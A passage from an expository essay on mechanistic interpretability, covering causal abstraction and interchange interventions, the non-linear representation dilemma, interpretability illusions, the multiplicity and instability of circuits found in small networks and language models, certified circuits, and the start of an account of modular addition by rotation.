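3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations leads the network to give that output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable needs a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and each layer must have at least one neuron to spare.
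5. The network gives the correct output on every input.

None of these is far-fetched for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision. They concede that the third can fail in theory, because a model's last layer may be too narrow to make every word in its vocabulary the top choice. Earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

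The two-neuron network shows why the theorem is true. With one neuron per variable, the network above runs P. Here is how to build a map under which it runs Q:

1. Number the four inputs from 1 to 4. Give the activations on input 1 the new coordinates (1, 1), those on input 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate alone now identifies the input, so we can read either of Q's intermediate values from it.
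2. Swapping one coordinate between different inputs produces a mixed pair such as (4, 1). There are twelve mixed pairs, and the network never reaches any of them by itself.
3. For each mixed pair, work out what Q would output after that swap.
4. Find a pair of activations that no input produces and that makes the network give this output. Let the map translate the mixed pair into these activations.

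For example, with (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, Q predicts an output of 0. The network outputs 0 when the activations are 0 and 5, so we assign these activations to the mixed pair, and the swap now gives the output Q predicts. The other eleven work the same way. Q then has an IIA of 100% in a network we designed to run P.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare neurons to carry a record of earlier values forward. There are always enough activation settings to assign, because the possible swaps are countable, while the real-valued settings that give a particular output are uncountable. The map in the example is a table of twelve answers that we worked out beforehand with Q, so the swaps test only the table, and we learn nothing about the network from them.

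The original P network shows why the second assumption matters. Its middle layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose the base is (0, 0) and we swap in the value of Q's first variable from a source input. Q predicts an output of 1 if the source is (1, 0) and 0 if the source is (0, 1). No map, however complex, could produce these two different results from the same activations, so intervention rules out Q. This seldom happens in large networks, because their layers tend to preserve nearly all the information in the input.

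### Perfect scores for untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with three kinds of map. The identity map matches each variable to its own set of neurons. The linear map is the one DAS normally uses. The non-linear map is a neural network that can be run backwards, and adding layers makes it more powerful.

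They first trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons on the hierarchical equality task, to an accuracy above 99%. With the non-linear map, the algorithm that computes both equalities had a nearly perfect IIA in every layer. With linear maps, it fitted well in the earlier layers but much worse in the third, which a researcher might have taken as evidence of where the network computes the equalities. The most powerful maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

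One algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues think the network contained the information but their maps were not powerful enough to extract it, because the network placed inputs with the same answer very close together.

Another of their tasks has the same form as the choice between P and Q. The input is three pairs of objects. Let *A*, *B* and *C* stand for "the first pair is equal", "the second pair is equal" and "the third pair is equal". One algorithm computes (*A* AND *B*) OR (*B* AND *C*), and the other computes *B* AND (*A* OR *C*). The two are extensionally equivalent. Which one fitted the trained networks better depended on the map:

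- With linear maps, the second algorithm had the higher IIA, and the first fell towards 50% in later layers.
- With small non-linear maps, the first algorithm fitted almost perfectly, while the second never did so in the middle layer.
- With large non-linear maps, both fitted almost perfectly everywhere.

For language models, they used a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people and then mentions one of them again, as in "Anna and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a melon to". The model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair, and the algorithm outputs the other name. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models that includes copies saved during training. They had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest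 learned the task.

With a non-linear map of eight layers, untrained models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The two small models fitted somewhat less well after training than before it, although they never learned the task. In the largest model, which began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, the eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage from the first step on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. (The result did not hold every time. In one of five further versions of this model, which started from different random weights, the researchers found no good alignment, perhaps because they did not tune the search enough.)

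These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. Exact abstraction requires this assumption because an intervention that changes nothing leaves the network with its own answer, and a wrong answer then contradicts the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on swaps between different inputs. After such a swap, the map can put the layer into whatever state leads to the right name. An untrained transformer still carries the names and their order in its activations, because random weights scramble information without destroying it. A powerful enough map can unscramble it, compute which name was repeated and write the answer into the layer, in which case the map itself is carrying out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues note that even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

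### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers discussed this problem long before transformers existed. An early proposal held that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that on this view almost everything implements every computation. Consider a rock over four seconds. Its atoms are never in the same arrangement twice, so it passes through four different physical states, *s*₁ to *s*₄. Suppose a simple machine alternates between states A and B. If we let "A" mean "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and "B" mean "*s*₂ or *s*₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, so by this definition it implements the machine. In 1992 John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the steps of a word-processing program.

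David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that these mappings cover only what happened, while a program also determines what would have happened if its input or internal state had been different. A word processor gives a different result if someone types a different letter, but the labels on the rock's four states don't specify what would have followed if the rock had started in B. Chalmers also required that a complex state divide into components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the components do.

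An interchange intervention tests this kind of counterfactual, so it is surprising that Sutter and colleagues' theorem survives it. The contrived map for Q gets every swap right, including those that no ordinary run would produce. It succeeds because it relies on a loose reading of Chalmers's second requirement, in which a "part" of the network can be any coordinate of a transformed layer, even one that depends on all the neurons at once. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore describes the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, one that probably applies to all earlier causal accounts of implementation.

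The theorem is weaker than theirs in one respect, because it covers only algorithms that compute the same function as the network. It does not let a network that adds count as a word processor. The network's behaviour still excludes every rule that gives different outputs. But with an unrestricted map, we can't choose among rules that give the same output for every input, and choosing among them was the reason for examining the network's internals.

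### Limiting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps have some independent support, since researchers have used them to find many kinds of variables, including ones for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and the state of a board game. The structure of networks also gives some reason to expect such variables. Each neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

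Some information may not be encoded linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol's position in the size of its activation vector and its identity in the vector's direction, so no linear map separates the two. The evidence for large language models is disputed, partly because researchers disagree about what "linear" means. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week on a circle. Sutter and colleagues consider this evidence of non-linear encoding, but Geiger, Harding and Icard consider it a two-dimensional linear feature and write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model.

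Sutter and colleagues call the result the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss an algorithm that the network uses, but if they allow any map, they will find algorithms that it does not use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. The same problem arose earlier with probes, where a powerful classifier may compute a property that the network never represented. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes, for example by measuring how well a probe can memorise random labels, but never agreed on one.

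Linear maps gave more sensible results in the experiments with Pythia. Their IIA rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the IIA of the largest non-linear maps was nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but admit that they have no argument to justify the preference. Researchers can still use an untrained copy of the network as a control. If a kind of map fits the untrained copy as well as the trained network, a high IIA with that kind of map is no evidence about what the network learned.

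Several incompatible algorithms can fit the same network even when the map between algorithm and network is limited, as Méloux and colleagues found with a small network.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is that the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists for a known list of inputs. It doesn't address whether a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. For example, the twelve-entry table for Q would be useless for a thirteenth case.

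Sutter and colleagues tested this with the largest Pythia model. Their main experiment tested the maps on new sentences that reused the names from fitting. When they fitted the maps with one set of names and tested them with another, no map worked for the untrained model, not even a complex one. For the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Apparently, the untrained model's map had memorised facts about particular names, while the trained model's map captured something that model does with names in general.

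This is the best evidence so far that interventions can tell a real alignment from a contrived one, even with a powerful map, but it comes from one task, one algorithm and one size of model. The test has to be demanding, because new sentences with familiar names did not expose the contrived alignment. The experiment only distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, which is easier than distinguishing two equivalent algorithms in a trained network. Nobody fitted a rival algorithm to the trained network to see whether it would pass too.

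Joshi and colleagues argue that interventions in general have a similar limit. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse requests more often, the researcher has shown this only under the conditions she tested. The change may not work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

### A defence of causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but keep the theory that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some permitted class of maps. They accept that if the class is unlimited, every network implements every algorithm for its task. The theorem is then useful because it guarantees that, for any suitable algorithm, some set of operations on the network can in principle control the network in the algorithm's terms. It does not follow that each of these algorithms *explains*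 what the network does.

They illustrate the gap with two circuits for the hierarchical equality task. Circuit M compares the first pair, compares the second pair and then compares the results. Circuit M* also compares the first pair, but it computes the final answer directly from all four objects and never uses the result of that comparison. M* contains no variable for "the second pair is equal", but we can define one, because the second pair is equal exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree. With this definition, M is an abstraction of M*. But the operations on M* that correspond to setting M's variables are odd. To set M's first comparison to "equal", we have to fix the matching value in M* and rewire the component that computes the answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

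Most people would deny that M* works by M's method. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this reaction to what we want from an explanation. They argue that the abstraction would give us about as much as we could ask for if we cared only about a fixed list of inputs and one system at one moment. But we usually want to predict the rest of a system's behaviour from a small sample. We may also want to know what it will do after further learning, and the task itself often has no sharp boundary.

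Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain her success by saying she uses M. We then expect her to solve it with up and down arrows as soon as she can tell them apart, because she only has to apply the same comparison to them. If she fails, we should conclude that she never had a general comparison. A contrived map supports no such prediction because it doesn't specify where arrows would go. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would be right on altered versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants gave the price in another currency.

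They overstate their defence when they write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks, which suggests that contrived alignments are only a theoretical threat. The networks did fail for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they learned nearly perfect maps, some of them on untrained models, for the algorithm with both equalities and for indirect object identification.

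The defence also changes what it means to say that a network implements an algorithm. M* does not produce its output by comparing the second pair, so a network can implement M in the minimal sense of Geiger, Harding and Icard even when M is not its operative rule. Their stricter standard, prediction of new behaviour, comes closer to identifying the operative rule. But extensionally equivalent rules give the same output for every input, so predictions about new inputs cannot favour one over the other. Predictions about further learning might do so, as Evans suggested for speakers. Interventions might too, if the researcher fixes the map before seeing the results.

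### Dormant pathways

Even a simple linear map can give a misleading result. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions on a subspace, such as those in DAS, can create an "interpretability illusion." The intervention changes the output as predicted, but it does so by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the feature the researcher had in mind.

For example, suppose a network receives a number *x* and has three neurons, with activations *x*, 0 and *x*. Its output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it outputs *x* entirely through the third neuron. The first neuron is inert, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

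A researcher suspects that the network stores *x* in the average of the first two neurons. She takes *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Average of first two | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Base after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |

To raise the average from 0.5 to 2.5, she adds 2 to both neurons, and the output becomes 5, as if the network had received the source. The same happens with any pair of numbers, so her IIA is 100%. Her conclusion is still wrong, because the swap took information from a neuron that has no effect on the output and sent it through one that is inactive in ordinary runs. If she sets both neurons to 0 in an ordinary run, the output does not change.

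Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in the same year. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the paper it answered. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method rather than from a basic flaw in it, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues have also made the second point.

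In the three-neuron network, the average of the first two neurons is a cause if a cause is anything we could change in order to change the output. In that sense, the experiment correctly found a way to control the network, which may be enough for someone who only wants to steer it. But the average doesn't carry the value during ordinary operation, so it is not a cause under a definition that requires this. A claim about the operative rule needs the second definition, because it concerns the steps that produce the outputs when nobody intervenes.

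A researcher can guard against this error by testing whether the network needs the components she has identified, not just whether it responds to them. The result depends on how she removes them. If she deletes only the average of the first two neurons and keeps their difference, the activations on *x* = 1 become 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Deleting the average has pushed the dormant neuron below zero, which makes the average look necessary even though the network never relied on it. Setting each of the two neurons to 0 correctly shows that the network needs neither, but only because this network keeps *x* in a single neuron. In a network that spreads its values over many neurons, she would first need to know which directions are active in ordinary runs.

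## How many explanations fit the same network

Researchers who test a network by intervention usually compare it with one or two algorithms they thought of beforehand. If the network is very small, they can instead list every candidate explanation of a certain kind and count how many pass the test. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained on exclusive-or and other logic gates.

### Counting the explanations

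Their main example is a network with two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it until it computed exclusive-or without errors, then looked for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search begins with the network's parts:

1. List every circuit that links the inputs to the output.
2. Delete everything else and run each circuit by itself. Keep the circuits that still compute exclusive-or without errors.
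3. Go through each remaining circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, choose a cutoff that divides its activations into 0s and 1s, so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on the values before it. Each consistent set of choices counts as one interpretation.

The algorithm-first search begins with a formula for exclusive-or. Méloux and colleagues tried every way of assigning the formula's intermediate values to groups of neurons, and kept an assignment if the network matched the formula after every interchange intervention (an IIA of 100%). To avoid counting near-duplicates, they discarded any assignment contained in a larger one. They call the remaining assignments perfect minimal mappings.

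The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, only two formulas were tried, both by hand. Both fit the network, with 159 perfect minimal mappings in total. This network had more mappings than most. A later batch of networks trained on a single gate averaged about 10 mappings per network, spread over two or three formulas.

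The interpretations also differ less than their number suggests. For a second exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first neuron computes "not both" in half of them, where its cutoff is −0.003, and "neither" in the other half, where its cutoff is 0.321. The neuron's activation evidently falls as more inputs are 1, so both gates are coarse measures of how many inputs are 1.

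Two of the 24 interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to the last neuron. One gate outputs 1 whenever the neuron's first input is 0, while the other also requires the second input to be 1. The gates give different results only when both inputs are 0, which never happens when the circuit runs normally. A researcher could decide between them by setting both inputs to 0, but the circuit-first search does not include such interventions.

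The algorithm-first search uses interventions, and it excluded far more explanations. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas on the second network, and only four passed. These four form two pairs. The formulas in each pair use the same neurons and differ only in which value they label 0 and which 1. That leaves P and a longer version of P, which computes exclusive-or and then checks again that at least one input is 1. Q failed. Intervention came close to identifying the algorithm in this network, but it did not settle where the algorithm is, because either of two neurons could serve as P's *a* OR *b*.

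### How two algorithms can both pass

P and Q can both get a perfect score in the same network if each is matched to different neurons. Here is a network in which this happens. Its first middle layer has three threshold units, which compute *a* OR *b*, *a* AND *b*, and a copy of *a*. Call their outputs *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃. The second middle layer has two units:

- *v*₁ is 1 when *u*₁ − *u*₂ + *u*₃ exceeds 1.5.
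- *v*₂ is 1 when *u*₁ − *u*₂ − *u*₃ exceeds 0.5.

The output is 1 when at least one of *v*₁ and *v*₂ is 1.

| *a* | *b* | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | *v*₁ | *v*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher matches P's intermediate values to *u*₁ and *u*₂. Whatever values she swaps in, one of the *v* units is on if *u*₁ is 1 and *u*₂ is 0, and neither is on otherwise, so the output is always *u*₁ AND NOT *u*₂, as P predicts. Another researcher matches Q's intermediate values to *v*₁, which computes *a* AND NOT *b*, and *v*₂, which computes *b* AND NOT *a*. The output is always *v*₁ OR *v*₂, as Q predicts. Both researchers get an IIA of 100%.

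We know how this network works, and both explanations are true of part of it. The network computes P's intermediate values, uses them to compute Q's, and then combines those. Its operative rule is a longer procedure that contains both explanations, though Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible. So the number of explanations that pass can be much larger than the number of rules the network might be running.

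The same network shows a weakness in the circuit-first search, which can accept a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour but not its steps. If we delete *u*₃ and *v*₁, then *v*₂ turns on whenever *u*₁ − *u*₂ exceeds 0.5, which is exactly when one input is 1. The remaining circuit computes exclusive-or without errors, so it counts as perfect. But *v*₂ now responds to both (0, 1) and (1, 0), while in the intact network it responds only to (0, 1). If we silence *v*₁ in the intact network, the answer for (1, 0) becomes wrong.

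### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks whose two middle layers had between two and five neurons each. The median number of explanations rose steeply:

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first (interpretations) | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first (perfect minimal mappings) | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the researchers could not test every circuit and skipped those that kept most of the network.

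A wider network has more neurons than it needs for one gate, which leaves room for redundant routes. Training it on several gates at once should use up some of that room. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer on one to six gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. Training the networks to a lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but otherwise made little difference.

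They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it, so the whole network has at least that many.

These results show that a perfect score on the standard criteria does not guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how many explanations a typical language model has. A network with two binary inputs has only four cases to get right, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has to handle a huge variety of text with the same components, and the experiment with several gates suggests that this could reduce the number of explanations. But language models also have far more components, which could increase it. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone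 who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to demonstrate it.

### Unstable circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the possible circuits in a language model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and a circuit could include or omit each one. Researchers therefore use automated searches. A typical search runs the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it, such as one with different names. It estimates how much the answer changes when a single connection carries the activation from the corrupted prompt, averages this effect over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

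Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts and the search settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

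The researchers drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched again for a circuit on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56%. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 80%. The effects of individual connections also varied across prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when the researchers calculated the effects exactly, and often larger than the mean when they used a popular approximation.

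Changing the settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, changing two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the task with years. The reported overlap of 8.6% means they shared only three connections. Both circuits gave the same answer as the full model about 80% of the time, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer one over the other.

In other cases, the circuits disagreed because they were poor. Those from the 100 resampled sets gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, on average, whereas all 85 circuits in the toy networks were perfect. In the variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish instability, which more prompts or better estimates could reduce, from a failure of identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well and no amount of data would help. Their experiments measure instability and cannot show how much of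 it would remain with unlimited data.

### Two analysts, one model

Analysts have to make many such choices, and often several options are defensible. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined what this means for explanations filed with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document, among other things, the general logic of the system and its algorithms. The Act doesn't require circuits, but a provider might offer one as evidence. Mahale argues that such a filing is worth something only if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would file a compatible explanation.

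Mahale registered the plan of the study before running it. It combined seven choices, with every option taken from published work:

- how to score the connections
- how to replace the activation of a connection outside the circuit
- how to corrupt the prompts
- how to measure a circuit's performance
- how strict a threshold to set for the circuit's size
- which wording of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to use

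One of the scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Mahale ran all of them on GPT-2 small with the indirect object task, and only 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many components.

Two of these combinations, chosen at random, led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it comes from a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposed that a statement should be fit to file only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it, with 80% as the most lenient threshold. How to measure performance was the most influential of the seven choices, but pairs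 that agreed on it still led to different statements 59.4% of the time.

Much of this disagreement is about circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. All the 10,000-connection circuits led to the same statement. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs that disagreed fell to 27.1%. The share was 38.2% for randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes, so the searches found something about the model.

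A difference in size can also make the overlap between two circuits low. The median pair had an overlap of 4%, but a circuit of 10 connections that lay entirely inside one of 10,000 would have an overlap of only 0.1% with it, even though the two would not be rival explanations.

The 27.1% is the more informative figure, and it is still high for evidence meant to support an audit. It comes from a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat the study on a Pythia model but had not done so by the August 2026 version. The figure also weights every combination equally, and 52% of the combinations that led to a statement used the same performance measure. Two real analysts might disagree more or less often, depending on which settings they prefer.

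### Many circuits, one mechanism?

A search might return different circuits even if the model always works the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this happened when they varied only the words in a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data. They then extracted circuits for each band, and for a mixture of all four, from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

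The 75 circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 37% on average. But circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts. Three further tests suggested that the differences between bands did not matter much:

- Connections that the search had selected for only one band helped the other bands almost as much. When the researchers added them to the connections shared by all circuits, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band they came from.
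- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to restore nearly all of a circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use.
- When the researchers copied the activations at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the four larger models gave the answer to the first prompt at least 94% of the time.

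They also checked that their comparison of circuits could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, a separate experiment confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

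This is good evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism, but weaker evidence that the model takes exactly the same steps for rare and common words. The activation swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed its answer. Swapping a finished answer would succeed regardless of how the model had reached it. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but only 72% in the other direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but those for rare words were not consistently larger, and the gap was mostly reversed.

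Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the study of GPT-2. If the circuits were versions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale compared their results prompt by prompt using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and got 0.015. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on a prompt about 60% of the time, but almost all of this agreement would be expected by chance given their overall success rates.

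The measurement shows that the extracted circuits are not interchangeable, but not that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task. The smallest circuits were right on only 51% of prompts, and their failures may be due to parts that the search left out. The largest were right on 95%. Two such circuits would agree on about 90% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so a low kappa reflects only the few prompts on which at least one fails. Those failures could also come from cutting the circuit out of the model, and the intact model may not make them.

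Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and mostly kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method on a different task. A model could copy common and rare words in the same way even if analysts using different settings describe its handling of indirect objects differently.

Neither study compared rival algorithms. Mahale's statements are about where a circuit lies, and a single procedure that starts in early layers and finishes in late ones could lead to both "mainly early layers" and "mainly late layers". Mahale considers the two statements contradictory, and they are as summaries of the whole mechanism, but they don't specify different steps the way P and Q do. To find out whether the circuits imply different rules, a researcher would have to work out an algorithm for each and find an intervention on the intact model for which the algorithms predict different answers.

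### Certificates and consensus

One remedy for unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that survive changes in the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times, and record how often each component ends up in the circuit.
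3. Include a component if its share of the runs exceeds a threshold τ, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no claim about it.

The included and excluded components then keep their status, with high statistical confidence, if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples. The number *r* is log(1.5 − τ)/log *p*, rounded down, where *p* is the probability of deleting an example.

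Suppose both τ and *p* are 0.9, which gives *r* = 4. If someone replaces four examples, all four are missing from about 66% of the runs (0.9⁴), so the replacement has no effect on those runs. In the worst case, it removes a component from all of the other 34%. If the component was in more than 90% of the runs before, it is still in more than about 56%, which is a majority.

Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits for GPT-2 small used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary circuits, with the same or higher accuracy. In image models, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images. Ordinary searches apparently select some components only because of the particular dataset used.

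The certificate covers changes to the examples, but not to the scoring method, the corruption or the other settings that Mahale varied. It also doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that fits. In the exclusive-or network, an algorithm that always returned the first perfect circuit on its list would be completely stable but would never return the other 84.

Researchers can also look for a consensus among several searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three and keeping the connections that most of them select. Requiring all the searches to agree would be too strict. In their largest model, the connections shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. If a model has two routes that can replace each other, different searches may select different ones, and a strict consensus would then omit both. A majority vote can also omit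 every route if there are several and each search selects at most one.

Reporting how much the searches agree is easier than combining them into one circuit. In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets overlap by more than 80% on average. Mahale proposes that analysts publish the range of settings they consider defensible and the share of those settings that lead to the same statement. Under either proposal, readers could see how much a result depends on the analyst. But agreement doesn't make a result correct, since analysts may all use the same flawed method, or only a minority may use a good one.

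### Untrained networks and simple explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that did not correct for the large number of comparisons found apparent brain activity. The paper argues that interpretability methods are open to the same kind of error, since many of them produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing an explanation against explicit alternatives.

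In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, untrained networks revealed a problem with the most powerful alignment maps. But untrained networks are a less useful control when they happen to do the task. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for random networks that computed a logic gate by luck, but those networks did compute the gate by some series of steps, so some of the explanations may have been right. Even when the untrained network cannot do the task, the control tests only whether a method responds to what a network has learned. If a trained network fits both P and Q, both would pass the test.

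Simplicity does not settle the choice either. In the enumeration study, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation, and the researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise quite different explanation. In the network with *u* and *v* units, preferring small circuits would even mislead us, because we would choose the circuit without *u*₃ and *v*₁, in which *v*₂ does something it never does in the intact network.

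Méloux and colleagues see more promise in a stricter causal test, which requires an explanation to account for the whole network and justify leaving out any component. The small circuit would fail this test because silencing *v*₁ changes the network's answer. P and Q would both be incomplete, but the longer procedure that contains them would pass. But in a language model, thousands of components may affect an answer. An explanation that covered them all would rule out many more competing explanations, but it might be too long for anyone to understand.

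## Networks whose procedure researchers claim to have worked out

Some networks are small enough, and their tasks simple enough, that researchers have tried to explain the whole network. The best-known examples add two numbers modulo *n*, the way people add hours on a clock, where *n* is 12. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

### Addition by rotation

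Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but failed on the test pairs. It answered nearly all the test pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

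They concluded that the trained network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. Let *w* = 2π*k*/*n*, where the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 wrap around the circle. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace *a* and *b* with the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
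3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With *k* = 1, the numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°, the position of 1. The scores are:

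| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

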